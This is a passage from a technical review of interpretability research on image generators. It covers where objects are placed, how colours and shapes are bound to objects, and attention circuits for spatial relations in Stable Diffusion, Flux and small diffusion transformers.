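The composition block supplied few features for any of these edits, which surprised Surkov and colleagues. But none of the edit categories involves moving an object. The two pictures also share their noise and most of their prompt, so they probably have similar layouts and composition-block features. The method selects features that differ between the runs, so it would tend to pass over that block even if the block controls the layout. RIEBench provides good evidence about changing objects and their appearance, but it doesn't test how objects are arranged.

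The benchmark also compares learned features with the 51,200 MLP neurons in each block. For the same amount of change to the original picture, learned features brought the edited picture closer to the edit prompt in every category except deleting objects. Neurons could still produce a good range of edits, so they may carry some of the same information.

### What the Flux studies add

The evidence from Flux, a diffusion transformer, is more limited. Surkov and colleagues trained an autoencoder on layer 18 and showed examples in which adding its features changed the picture. They added each feature to the output of every layer from 18 onwards, so the examples don't show which of those layers caused the change.

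Shabalin and colleagues also studied layer 18 and added features to chosen areas of the picture during the first five of seven steps. The effects generally matched what the features responded to, but only when the prompt was already related to them. A feature for anime style changed the result for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting features sometimes worked but removed only small details. Shabalin and colleagues suggest that features in later layers have little effect unless they fit what earlier layers have produced.

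These experiments show that a feature's effect in Flux can depend on the rest of the computation, but neither study measured whether objects moved. Tinaz and colleagues expect diffusion transformers to learn concepts similar to those U-Nets learn, and point out that their lack of skip connections should make interventions easier. Repeating the quarter experiment in Flux would be a natural next step.

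### Following features from step to step

Training a separate autoencoder for each step makes it hard to tell whether a cat feature from the beginning of a run corresponds to one from the end. Yeung and colleagues addressed this by training one autoencoder across whole runs, using activations from the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points in a 50-step run.

Much of the activation at each point carries over from the previous point. A linear prediction from the previous activations explained about 67% of the variation at later points. Yeung and colleagues therefore gave the autoencoder the first activations and, for each later point, only the part that the prediction had missed. Each learned feature then describes a change that appears during the run and may persist. For 64% of these features, at least three fifths of the effect fell within one of the five intervals between points,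 compared with 4% of features from an autoencoder trained on the full activations.

A probe that finds an object's position halfway through a run may be detecting information that the network computed much earlier and kept. The probe's success does not show that the network computes the position at that step.

Yeung and colleagues tested whether their features reflect when something changes by switching prompts during the run, for example from a cat to a tiger. They used 290 pairs of prompts from RIEBench and four possible times for the switch. The five features that changed most identified the correct time in 60% of cases. For the autoencoder trained on full activations, the figure was 25%, no better than chance. When the second prompt was used from the start, the method correctly attributed the difference to the first interval in 260 of 290 cases.

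The method isn't limited to U-Nets, since it also worked on a diffusion transformer that draws pictures from a class label instead of a written prompt. Using the autoencoder's five most informative features, a classifier identified the time of a label switch with 62% accuracy. An autoencoder modelled on *TIDE* reached 54%, and chance was one third.

These features show when a change occurs, but Yeung and colleagues say the features' meaning and causal role are still open questions. Five features were not enough to identify the kind of edit. The prompt pairs also share a limitation with RIEBench, since none of its categories involves a new arrangement of objects. The same method could show when an instruction about position takes effect if the prompt switched from "a cat to the left of a dog" to "a cat to the right of a dog".

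### Position without the reason for it

The quarter experiment and the probe interventions are evidence that maps of activity help determine where objects appear, at least in Stable Diffusion 1.4. If cat features are active on the left early in the run, the cat will probably appear on the left, and moving that activity can move the cat. But the map could be the same whether the cat is on the left because the prompt specified that position or because the noise happened to make that side more likely.

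A failure in RIEBench shows that features can influence where an object is placed without determining whether it is drawn. When Surkov and colleagues tried to delete an object by removing its features from the place where it stood, the object commonly moved to another spot. The prompt still named the object, and probably caused the model to draw it elsewhere by acting through attention.

The same gap exists for relations between objects. Tinaz and colleagues illustrate their method with the prompt "An apple in a basket", moving the apples to the bottom right of the picture, but they score only where the apples end up. If the basket moved too, that would suggest that the model keeps the relation "in" when one of its objects moves. If only the apples moved, the features would have set their position without preserving the relation. Scoring both objects would distinguish these outcomes, though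 later layers could restore the relation even if the apple features didn't represent it.

Tinaz et al., Surkov et al., Yeung et al. and *CASL* (2026) all train their autoencoders on the values from one position at a time, which makes relations harder to find. A single position could still carry a relation, because attention may already have brought information about the basket to the apple's position. But if the relation exists only in the comparison between two positions, no feature in the dictionary will represent it.

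Some learned features do sound relational. After looking at pictures that strongly activated them, a language model labelled one feature in SDXL Turbo's composition block "Concept of containment or organized enclosure" and another "Handling or manipulating various objects". Surkov and colleagues also suggest that some features in the middle block may indicate how objects relate to each other. However, the ones they describe mostly mark places, such as the left part of an animal's face or the left border of the main object. The labels need testing, because a "containment" feature could simply respond to boxes and drawers. Comparing its activity for a ball in a box and a ball beside the same box would show whether it does.

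## Which attribute belongs to which object

Image generators are much worse at colouring two objects correctly than at colouring one. In *Color Bind*, Shomer Chai, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured the difference with prompts such as "a teal colored hat and a blanched-almond colored backpack". They used 35 colours that Stable Diffusion draws reliably on single objects. They outlined each object in the picture and counted it as correct if one of its main colours was close enough to the requested one.

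| Model | One object | Two objects, similar colours | Two objects, dissimilar colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Flux | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

Many of the errors were swaps or leaks, in which an object had the colour meant for the other one. When Shomer Chai and colleagues accepted either of the prompt's two colours on either object, the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on dissimilar colours rose from 0.26 to 0.50.

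### Recognising concepts and recognising objects

Uselis and colleagues define the difference for models that turn pictures and queries into vectors and score each match by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the vectors. A model recognises the concepts in a scene if every colour that is present scores higher than every colour that is absent, and likewise for shapes. It recognises the objects if every object that is present scores higher than every combination that is absent:

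$$\min_{o\ \text{present}} s(x, o) \;>\; \max_{o'\ \text{absent}} s(x, o')$$

Here $s(x,o)$ is the score of picture $x$ for the query $o$, such as "red square". Uselis and colleagues count a model as binding only if it does both.

A model that simply adds concepts passes one test and fails the other. Suppose that every colour and shape has its own axis, and a picture of a red square and a blue circle gets the vector red + square + blue + circle. The query "red square" gets red + square. The scores are then:

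| Query | In the picture? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, square or circle | Yes | 0.50 |
| Green or triangle | No | 0 |
| Red square or blue circle | Yes | 0.71 |
| Blue square or red circle | No | 0.71 |
| Green square | No | 0.35 |

The model recognises all four concepts but can't distinguish the red square from the blue square. It does reject the green square, so it would get a perfect score on a test where every wrong answer was an object in a colour that wasn't present.

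### Object vectors in CLIP

Sums of object vectors approximate CLIP's text vectors even better than its picture vectors. They account for 90% to 92% of the variation in the text vectors, compared with 47% to 69% for an untrained text encoder.

Uselis and colleagues also edited scene vectors by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's, for example to change a red cube into a blue one. On rendered scenes of simple solids, a probe classified the edited vectors as the intended scene 98% of the time. The rate was 86% when the object vectors came from pictures of single objects, so an object's vector is partly the same whether the object appears alone or with another.

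In another experiment, they subtracted either the concept vectors or the object vectors from each scene vector and trained new linear probes on what was left:

| Subtracted from the scene vector | Concepts, from pictures | Objects, from pictures | Concepts, from text | Objects, from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Concept vectors | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
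| Object vectors | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The vector left after subtracting the concept vectors must still contain some information about colour, because "red cube" can be read from it, and that implies that something is red. But a linear probe for "red" could no longer find this information. A researcher who had searched only for single concepts would have concluded that the remaining vector was empty, although most of the objects could be identified from it.

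As a baseline, probes recovered the objects with an accuracy of 0.71 from an untrained image encoder and 0.60 from an untrained text encoder. Much of what the probes find is therefore present before the encoders are trained.

Koishigarina and colleagues (2026), whom Uselis and colleagues cite, found that CLIP's picture and text vectors each encode which attribute belongs to which object, but that CLIP often fails to match these pairings across the two. Uselis and colleagues suggest that CLIP fails because it memorises object vectors, so its two encoders share no rule for building new ones. To test this, they trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from a list of each object's concepts, then tried them on objects left out of training. Concept recognition exceeded 80% once the training data covered more than 30% of the objects, but object recognition for CLIP's picture vectors never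 exceeded 20%.

### Transformers that learn to multiply

Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of small transformer encoders from scratch, each with about 20 million parameters. One encoded scenes of up to two objects and the other encoded queries. In the main experiments, both received lists of symbols instead of pixels, although the researchers report similar results with pictures. The test scenes contained only objects that were missing from the training data, and the wrong answers came from swapping attributes between the two objects in a scene.

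The more possible objects there were, the smaller the share of combinations the transformers needed before they could bind new ones. With 400 possible objects, they needed about half of the combinations. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. In the largest setting, with 125,000 possible objects, going from 30% to 40% raised object recognition from below chance to almost perfect. Recognising concepts required much less data.

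To find out what rule the transformers had learned, the researchers tried to predict their scene vectors with three formulas. The simplest adds a vector $u$ for each colour and shape. Another adds, for each object $i$, the product of a colour vector and a shape vector:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{2}\left(u_{\text{colour}_i} + u_{\text{shape}_i}\right) \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{2} v_{i,\text{colour}_i} \odot v_{i,\text{shape}_i}$$

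The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, which gives a much shorter result than the tensor product. The last formula replaces the two products with a single product over all the colours and shapes in the scene. The additive formula failed to recognise objects, and the single product did best. Across about 500 trained models, the ones that handled new objects well also had vectors that the single product predicted well.

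Multiplication helps with new objects because the vectors for "red" and "square" can be multiplied even if the model has never seen a red square. But the formulas being compared differ in more than whether they add or multiply. The vectors $v$ are different for each object's place in the list, while the vectors $u$ are the same for every place. An additive formula with separate vectors for each place would also give swapped scenes different sums, so part of the advantage might come from the separate vectors.

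### From CLIP to image generators

CLIP is an embedding model and does not generate images, but some image generators use its text encoder. *DreamRenderer* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL among them, while Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux rely on T5, a language model trained only on text. The findings about CLIP may not apply to these newer models.

Even for the older models, CLIP's failure to match texts with pictures doesn't by itself show that the generator has the same problem, because the generator never compares the text vector with CLIP's picture vector. It also receives a vector for every token of the prompt, whereas CLIP's matching score uses one summary vector for the whole text.

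The probe results are more relevant because CLIP computes its summary from the vector of the end-of-text token, which Stable Diffusion 1.4 also receives, along with the other tokens' vectors. If Uselis and colleagues' result holds for the larger version of CLIP that this generator uses, the generator receives the correct pairing of colours and objects even when it draws the wrong one. It would then have failed to use the information, possibly because CLIP's vectors for objects follow no simple rule that it could learn.

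Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, compare OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, with Stable Diffusion 2, which uses the same text encoder. They turned the generator into a classifier by adding noise to a picture and choosing the prompt under which the model predicted the noise best. In scenes with two naturally coloured fruits or vegetables, Stable Diffusion 2 chose the right colour for the named object 21% of the time and the other object's colour 64% of the time. OpenCLIP chose the right colour 11% of the time and the other object's colour 87% of the time.

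Stable Diffusion 2 was more accurate in five of the seven comparisons, which also covered attributes such as shape and size. It was much less accurate on materials, at 7.9% against 25.9%, although Fathi and colleagues write that it was more accurate in all the additional categories. Both models share a text encoder, so the differences must arise in what each model does with the encoder's output.

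### How text encoders assemble a phrase

*Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to see what a text encoder has computed at each layer. The method takes the token vectors from an intermediate layer, applies the encoder's final normalisation, and passes the result to the diffusion network in place of the finished encoding, so the network generates an image from a partly processed prompt. The researchers did this at every fourth layer of the encoders in Stable Diffusion 2.1 (OpenCLIP) and Deep Floyd (T5). For the main results, they kept only prompts for which the model generated a correct image with the complete encoder.

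In Deep Floyd, simple concepts appeared earlier than combinations:

| Prompt | Layers at which correct pictures appeared |
|---|---|
| One object | 4 to 16 |
| One object with a colour | 16 to 20 |
| Two objects, each with a colour | 20 to 24 |

For the prompt "a pink snail and an orange donut", the colours matched the objects only at layer 24. In another example, the picture from an early layer contained a raccoon, a rocket, and the colours blue and pink, but the rocket wasn't blue until the last layer. Toker and colleagues compare the early layers to a "bag of concepts". In Deep Floyd's encoder, both colours often appeared before both objects, while in Stable Diffusion's, both objects came first.

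These experiments intervene on a working generator. Skipping the last layers of the text encoder keeps the objects and colours in the picture but pairs them wrongly, so the correct pairing depends partly on processing that happens before any image unit becomes active. The early layers might still contain the pairing in another form. The diffusion network was trained only on finished encodings, so if it couldn't use that form, the picture would show the same errors as if the pairing were absent.

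*Diffusion Lens* also found that T5 and CLIP process grammar differently. In prompts with two nouns, one noun often depends on the other. With T5, the governing noun more often appeared first, in about half of the cases, wherever it stood in the prompt. With CLIP, the noun that came first in the prompt usually appeared first. This difference may contribute to Flux's better scores, since binding relies on knowing which adjective belongs to which noun. However, Flux also differs from Stable Diffusion in size, design and training data.

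A later paper, *Follow the Flow* (2025), examined the finished token vectors and found that information passes from one item of a prompt to another in 11% of cases, not always following the prompt's grammar. In "a pool by a table", the word "pool" can turn the table into a billiard table. Information can therefore leak between items in the text encoder, although in most cases it does not. The tokens of one item also contain unequal amounts of its meaning, and removing those that contributed little improved the match between picture and prompt by 21% in relative terms.

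*CCG Diffusion* (2026) combines several methods for improving binding and measures what each contributes in two generators: Stable Diffusion, which reads prompts through CLIP, and Sana, which uses the language model Gemma. Guiding the attention layers helped more in Stable Diffusion, while adding placement instructions to the prompt helped more in Sana. For colour, the added instructions were only about a third as effective in Stable Diffusion as in Sana. *CCG Diffusion* suggests that CLIP represents such instructions less well than Gemma does, but the two generators differ in more than their text encoders.

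Newer image generators keep processing the prompt while they generate the picture. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) applies the *Diffusion Lens* method to text tokens inside a diffusion transformer, after they have received information from a reference picture. In such a model, the text encoder could leave the pairing of attributes with objects incomplete, and the generator could still correct it in the text tokens.

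### Learning attributes before combinations

An image generator can also learn to combine attributes without a text encoder. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small U-Net diffusion models on pictures that each showed one shape. The models received three binary values instead of a prompt, one each for shape (circle or triangle), size (large or small) and color (red or blue). The researchers trained them on a large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in one attribute, and held out the other four combinations.

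The model drew rough shapes and sizes correctly by the fourth pass through the data, but it drew most objects red, the most common colour, until about the tenth. Around the twentieth pass, it could draw blue objects that were one attribute away from the training data. It could not draw the small blue triangle, which is two attributes away, until around the fortieth.

Okawa and colleagues explain the sudden success with a simple model. If the chance of learning an attribute is $p$ at every step, the chance of having learned all $n$ of them after $t$ steps is

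$$P = \left(1 - (1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With $p = 0.1$, the chance of having learned a given attribute is 41% after five steps and 88% after twenty. The chance of having learned all three attributes rises from 7% to 68%. "Multiplicatively" in the title refers to these chances and is unrelated to the multiplied vectors that Uselis and colleagues found.

The choice of training examples also mattered. In another run, the only small object in the training data was a blue triangle. When Okawa and colleagues asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles, and further training with the missing combinations didn't fix this. The model had evidently tied "small" to "triangle" because the original data contained no other small shape.

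The original result is evidence that a generator doesn't need a dedicated neuron for every combination of attributes, since the model had no training pictures of small blue triangles from which to learn one. But each picture contained only one object, so the study tested whether the model could combine attributes, not whether it could bind them to the right object when a picture has two.

### Attention that follows the colour

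In a U-Net with cross-attention, colour words in the prompt affect the picture through attention, so a misdirected attention head could put a colour on the wrong object. Fathi and colleagues mapped where the word "carrot" received attention in Stable Diffusion 2, using a picture of a carrot and an eggplant. Attention went to the carrot when the prompt was "an orange carrot and another object", but moved to the eggplant when it was "a purple carrot and another object". In pictures with the colours swapped, attention again went to the object with the colour named in the prompt.

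Fathi and colleagues take this as evidence that cross-attention itself routes words by colour. Another explanation is that the text encoder had already linked the colour to the right noun. The vector for "carrot" in "a purple carrot" probably contains information about purple. In a picture without a purple carrot, both the carrot and the eggplant match half of the description, so attention to the eggplant need not be a binding error. The maps also average over all layers, and Fathi and colleagues didn't change the attention to see whether the result changed.

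In a related test, they had the model redraw a picture of a table and a round clock. With the prompt "a square table and another object", square shapes appeared on the clock, while the table changed little. This did not happen without the word "square". The adjective therefore affected the wrong object, though the test does not show whether attention was responsible.

SynGen, an earlier method that Shomer Chai and colleagues included in their benchmark, comes closer to a causal test. During generation, it adds a penalty that pushes an adjective's attention map towards that of its noun and away from those of other words. On pairs of dissimilar colours, its accuracy was 0.56, compared with 0.28 for the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. But on single objects, its accuracy was 0.45, below the unmodified model's 0.51. SynGen enforces the penalty by adjusting the noisy picture, which changes other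 activations too, so we can't attribute the gain to attention alone.

### The middle layers of Flux

Zhou and colleagues changed attention directly in versions of Flux that follow a depth map or an outline drawing. The user marks where each object belongs and describes it. During generation, the method blocks some of the attention so that the patches inside an object's region can attend only to each other and to that object's description. Zhou and colleagues call this hard binding and tried it in different parts of the network's 57 attention layers.

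| Layers with hard binding | Objects drawn correctly | Pictures with every object correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 23.6% |
| Near the input | 57.1% | 22.5% |
| Middle | 71.9% | 37.1% |
| Near the output | 57.6% | 20.0% |

The benefit in the middle layers grew with the number of objects. With two objects, the share drawn correctly rose from 71.3% to 79.0%, and with six it rose from 47.6% to 69.4%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the middle layers draw the individual objects, while the layers near the input and output process the picture as a whole.

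Zhou and colleagues also protect Flux's text tokens from mixing between objects. They make an extra copy of each object's patches and let that object's description read only from the copy. Without this step, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 67.2%, so mixing can also happen through the text tokens.

These results are good causal evidence that attention between objects in the middle layers contributes to binding errors in Flux. The scores count position as well as colour, but every version in the table received the same kind of guidance about where objects belong. The experiment doesn't show how the unmodified model correctly pairs attributes with objects, because the user tells the modified model which patches belong to which object.

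*Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a cross-attention head that links the patches of each object to the word for its shape. The head is active in the later sampling steps, after other heads have marked where each object should go. Such a head could bind an attribute to an object by sending information from the attribute's word to the object's patches, even if no neuron represented that combination.

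### Patches of the same object

Hard binding works because someone has outlined the objects. Without those outlines, a model would need its own signal of which patches belong to the same object. Researchers have looked for such a signal in DINOv2 and other vision transformers, none of which generate images.

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell from two patches' vectors whether the patches showed the same object. A probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

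| Vision transformer | Accuracy of the best probe |
|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% |
| Trained on ImageNet labels | 84.2% |
| CLIP | 82.9% |
| MAE (trained to fill in hidden patches) | 76.3% |

As in the earlier example of colours and shapes, linear probes did worse than probes that multiplied entries of the two vectors. Probes that could multiply any channel of one vector by any channel of the other did better than probes that could multiply only matching channels. Li and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread over many channels. A search for single neurons that mark an object's patches would probably miss much of this signal.

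Li and colleagues also intervened on DINOv2. When they shuffled the part of each patch's vector that the probe used, so that patches received one another's grouping signals, the model's score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. When they replaced that part with the correct signal for each object, the score rose to 37.0%. The model evidently contains grouping information that helps with this task, but the researchers had to retrain the part that draws the outlines each time, and they do not claim to have proved a causal link.

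*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found that the signal weakens with distance. In DINOv3, a probe gave two nearby patches of a very large object a 74% chance of belonging together, but only 50% when they were 22 to 32 patches apart. The probe also confused objects of the same class 12 to 13 percentage points more often than objects of different classes. A simple measure of how similar the patches looked accounted for about half of this gap.

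A signal that partly groups patches by class could help a model colour a square and a circle, but it would be less useful for a red dog beside a blue dog. Li and colleagues saw a similar limit in DINOv2. In a picture of three red cars and a red boat, the network's middle layers separated the individual cars, while later layers increasingly grouped them together.

No published study seems to have applied this probe to an image generator. It might not work there, because MAE, which also learns by repairing damaged pictures, had the weakest grouping signal. But diffusion models are guided by a prompt as they remove noise, and captions may encourage grouping, as Li and colleagues suggest they do in CLIP.

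### Evidence for each possible carrier

A neuron that responded only to red squares would link the colour to the shape, and a large layer could have room for such neurons for common pairs of colour and shape. None of the generator experiments described here switched such a neuron on or off. Okawa and colleagues' results with held-out shapes show that a generator can combine attributes without having learned every combination, but it may still use dedicated neurons for familiar combinations.

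There is better evidence for sums of object vectors, because Uselis and colleagues could exchange one object for another by subtracting the first object's vector and adding the second's. They tested the edited vectors with probes and by searching for the matching scene in CLIP's own space, but they didn't give the vectors to a generator. That would be difficult because Stable Diffusion reads many token vectors, and the object to be replaced may have left traces in several of them.

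Experiments on image generators provide causal evidence that attention affects binding. Blocking attention between objects improved binding in Flux, and SynGen's penalty improved it in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Toker and colleagues' results also suggest that skipping the last layers of the text encoder can break a correct pairing. Attention and concept neurons could also work together, if attention brings "red" to the patches of the square and this activates colour neurons there. A researcher could check this by recording colour neurons in Flux with and without hard binding in the middle layers. If attention determines where these neurons become active, blocking it between the objects should stop "red" neurons from being active in the patches of the blue circle.

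## How objects are related in space

The best image generators now usually put an object on the side of the picture that the prompt asks for. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?*, tested 22 generators on pairs of prompts that describe the same arrangement in two ways. Suppose a man faces the viewer and a dog sits on his left. The dog is then on the right of the picture, so one prompt would ask for a dog to the right of the man as the viewer sees him, and the other for a dog on the man's own left. For scenes with two objects, some of the results were:

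| Generator | Correct placement, viewer's left and right | Correct placement, object's own left and right |
|---|---|---|
| Seedream 5.0 | 94.0% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 90.7% | 65.9% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 87.7% | 60.4% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 81.8% | 44.4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 50.0% | 32.8% |

The prompts also cover front and back. Missing or extra objects count as errors, so some of FLUX.1-dev's failures may not involve placement.

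The second column is lower mainly because the generators treat "left" as the left of the picture. When an object's own left was the viewer's right, or the reverse, accuracy averaged 68.5% for prompts written from the viewer's point of view and 18.8% for prompts written from the object's. With the object's point of view, the generators followed the picture's left and right instead in 74.1% of the pictures where the scorer could find everything. Both prompts describe the same picture, so the arrangement itself can't explain the lower accuracy.

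Much of the research on neurons and learned features uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, a far weaker model. According to *Why Settle for Mid* (2025), it drew both objects in the right arrangement in only 16% to 22% of its pictures, depending on the direction. Most of the failures were missing objects, since only 27% to 33% of the pictures contained both. Of the pictures with both objects, 61% to 66% had the right arrangement, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two opposite directions. If researchers find no units that represent "left of" in this model, the reason might be that the model has hardly learned the relation.

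Scores on GenEval, an older and widely used benchmark, also differ greatly between models. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports a position score of 0.85 for its own model, compared with 0.34 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 0.22 for FLUX.1-dev. However, *EPIC* (2026) describes the benchmark as largely saturated and gives examples of pictures that the benchmark's scorer rejected but a language model accepted. *Lens* uses a language model to rewrite each GenEval prompt so that the relation is easy to draw and check, which may account for part of its score.

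### Combinations missing from the training data

A generator trained on billions of captions has probably seen most common arrangements, so a high score doesn't show that it can apply "left of" to an unfamiliar combination. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, trained small diffusion models from scratch on rendered scenes, which let them choose what to leave out. Each of their three tasks combines two properties with ten possible values each:

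| Task | Scene | Properties combined |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | A sphere and a cube | Colour of the sphere, colour of the cube |
| Counting | One to ten spheres of the same colour | Number, colour |
| Spatial relations | A brown sphere and a second sphere | Direction from the brown sphere, colour of the second sphere |

The researchers laid out each task's 100 combinations in a 10-by-10 grid and removed up to eight of its ten diagonals from the training data, which still left examples of every colour, number and direction. The models received a code for each value instead of a written prompt.

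The models stayed accurate for attributes and spatial relations on combinations from the training data, however many others were missing. On held-out combinations, accuracy fell in all three tasks as the researchers removed more combinations from the training data. It fell least for attributes and most sharply for spatial relations. With half of the combinations missing, a wrong colour was usually similar to the right one and a wrong count was usually off by one, but wrong directions followed no clear pattern. Larger training sets helped, but longer training didn't.

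The brown sphere could be anywhere in the picture, so the models couldn't learn a direction as a fixed spot on the canvas. But the held-out combinations paired a familiar direction with a familiar colour, and the reference object was always the same brown sphere. The result therefore shows that the models had partly tied directions to colours, but not whether they could tell "cat left of dog" from "dog left of cat" if they had seen only one of the two.

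Counting was harder to learn. With 10,000 training pictures and every number equally common, a U-Net at its best drew a single sphere correctly every time but ten spheres only 44% of the time. With further training, it increasingly drew too few. Its accuracy recovered when the training set grew to 100,000 pictures. Confining each object to its own sector of the picture helped even more. In a version with cars and varied backgrounds, this raised accuracy from 70.0% to 99.2% with 10,000 pictures. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be keeping many similar objects apart. A sphere neuron could be active in all the sphere pictures, and only the number of separate peaks in its feature map would reflect the number of spheres.

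Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on about 1,500 pictures with captions about positions or numbers. The model became more accurate on spatial relations but less accurate on counting, although its training error fell for both. Relations thus seem fairly easy to learn from examples but hard to apply to new combinations.

### A task small enough to take apart

Wang, Fan and Pan traced how a generator gets from the word "above" to a place in the picture, which none of these scores shows. Their paper, *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, uses small models that they trained for the purpose. A typical prompt is "red square above and to the left of blue circle". The prompts draw on three shapes, two colours and eight relations (the four sides and the four diagonals), and the two objects always differ in both shape and colour. The training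 set had 10,000 pictures, each 128 pixels wide with a plain grey background.

In these transformers, the prompt can influence the image only through cross-attention. The largest has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. Wang, Fan and Pan trained versions of it with different text encoders. One encoder was T5, which takes context into account. Another was a table that gives every token a fixed random vector, plus a code for the token's position in the prompt. The random vectors contain no information about a word's meaning or its neighbours, so the image network has to do all the combining itself. A third version left out the position code, and a later one used CLIP.

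| Text encoder | Shapes | Colours | Colour matches shape | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors with word order | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| T5 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Random vectors without word order | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

A picture gets credit for the relation only if both objects are correct. In the first three rows, about 98% of pictures with the right objects also had the right relation. The scoring is lenient, since it accepts a square above and to the left of a circle when the prompt asks for "above". Stricter scoring lowers the first two results to about 0.75.

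The last row is close to what guessing would give. Without word order, the words "red", "square", "above", "blue" and "circle" fit four scenes, because either shape can be red and either can be on top. Two of the four have the right colours on the right shapes, and one of those also has the right relation. If the model draws suitable shapes 86% of the time and otherwise guesses, it should score about 0.43 for matching colours to shapes and 0.21 for the relation. A representation that simply adds up its concepts loses order in the same way.

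During training, the models learned colours first, then shapes, then which colour goes with which shape, and finally spatial relations. With T5, they learned faster and the stages were closer together. Spatial relations, learned last here, were also the hardest to recombine in Jeong and colleagues' experiments, although the two studies measured different things.

### From a relation word to a place on the canvas

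To find out which heads matter, Wang, Fan and Pan sorted image patches by the object they end up showing and prompt words by their type, such as shape or relation. For each head, they then measured how much attention went from one group to the other. In the model with random vectors, two heads stood out. Take the prompt "red square above blue circle":

1. Head 8 in layer 2, the relation head, links image patches to the word "above". Patches near the top of the canvas attend to it most.
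2. The head writes a tag into the patches it has selected, which marks them as the place for the first object in the prompt.
3. Head 3 in layer 4, the object head, links the tagged patches to the word "square" and brings information about that shape to them.
4. The remaining layers and denoising steps turn this information into a square.

The first step works before there is anything in the picture. Each patch has a fixed code for its place on the grid, and the relation head compares this code with the vector for the relation word. If $g_p$ is the code for patch $p$ and $v$ is the word's vector, the match score is

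$$\text{score}(p) = (W_Q\, g_p)\cdot(W_K\, v)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that the head uses to compute queries and keys. For "above", the scores rise smoothly from the bottom of the canvas to the top. For "below and to the right", the map of scores is the sum of the maps for "below" and "right", so the head doesn't need a separate solution for each diagonal.

The relation head is active from the first denoising step. The object head becomes active later, around steps four to eight of 14, and its function stays the same regardless of which relation the prompt names or which shape comes first. Matching a tagged patch to the right shape word presumably depends on the code for word order, since nothing else marks "square" as the first shape.

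Wang, Fan and Pan then switched off each head's attention to particular words. Removing the relation head's attention to relation words reduced accuracy on relations from 67% to 33%, while doing the same to other heads made almost no difference. Removing the object head's attention to shape words reduced accuracy on shapes from 90% to 76%, and again no other head had much effect. The starting values come from a separate evaluation and don't match those in the table above. Each ablation mainly reduced accuracy on the property it targeted, which is good evidence that the model handles relations and shapes separately.

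Neither ablation caused complete failure, though. Without the relation head, the model still got a third of the relations right, well above the one in eight that Wang, Fan and Pan treat as chance. One likely reason is that several other heads link relation words to the second object, which may still end up in roughly the right place. The drop for shapes was even smaller, so the model must have other ways of getting a shape word to the right patches.

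Another experiment tested whether the object head uses the tags. The researchers gave it artificial image patches that consisted only of the position codes and the relation head's output. Patches with the tag attended to "square", while attention without the tags showed no clear pattern. This shows that the tag is enough to direct the object head's attention, though the experiment did not generate an image.

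Wang, Fan and Pan found relation heads in three of the four model sizes. The smallest model had none, and it got about 5% of relations right on the stricter score.

This circuit handles a relation between two objects by assigning each one a place on the canvas. Given "a square above a circle", the relation head favours the top of the canvas for the square, regardless of where the circle is. This works well for two shapes on an empty background, because a square near the top will almost always be above a circle near the bottom. If the prompt also put the circle in the top corner, favouring the top of the canvas would not be enough to place the square above it.

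### When one word carries both the relation and the object

In the model that used T5, the same search turned up no clear relation head. Wang, Fan and Pan therefore hid one prompt word at a time from the image network:

| Hidden word | Effect |
|---|---|
| Relation word, colour word or filler | Little change |
| First shape word | Relation accuracy falls by 15% |
| Second shape word | Accuracy on shapes, colour matching and relations falls by 50% |
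| Marker for the end of the prompt | All scores collapse |

The generator could evidently place the objects without the vector for "above", because T5 had already copied the relation into the vectors of other words, especially the second shape word.

To separate the contents of that vector, the researchers averaged it over many prompts. They approximated it as the sum of one vector for each of four properties:

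$$V^{*}_{\text{shape 2}} \approx V_{\text{shape 2}} + V_{\text{colour 2}} + V_{\text{shape 1}} + V_{\text{relation}}$$

The sum accounts for 73% of the variation in T5's vectors. The second shape alone explains 37.5% and the relation 12.1%. The generator then passes each vector through its own small trained network, after which the relation explains 21.3% and the second shape only 14.9%. The generator therefore seems to have learned to strengthen the part needed to place objects.

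The researchers then looked for heads that turn the relation part into a gradient over the canvas, and found one in layer 3. The two models therefore work similarly on the image side. The main difference is that one model gets the relation from the relation word and the other gets it from a shape word.

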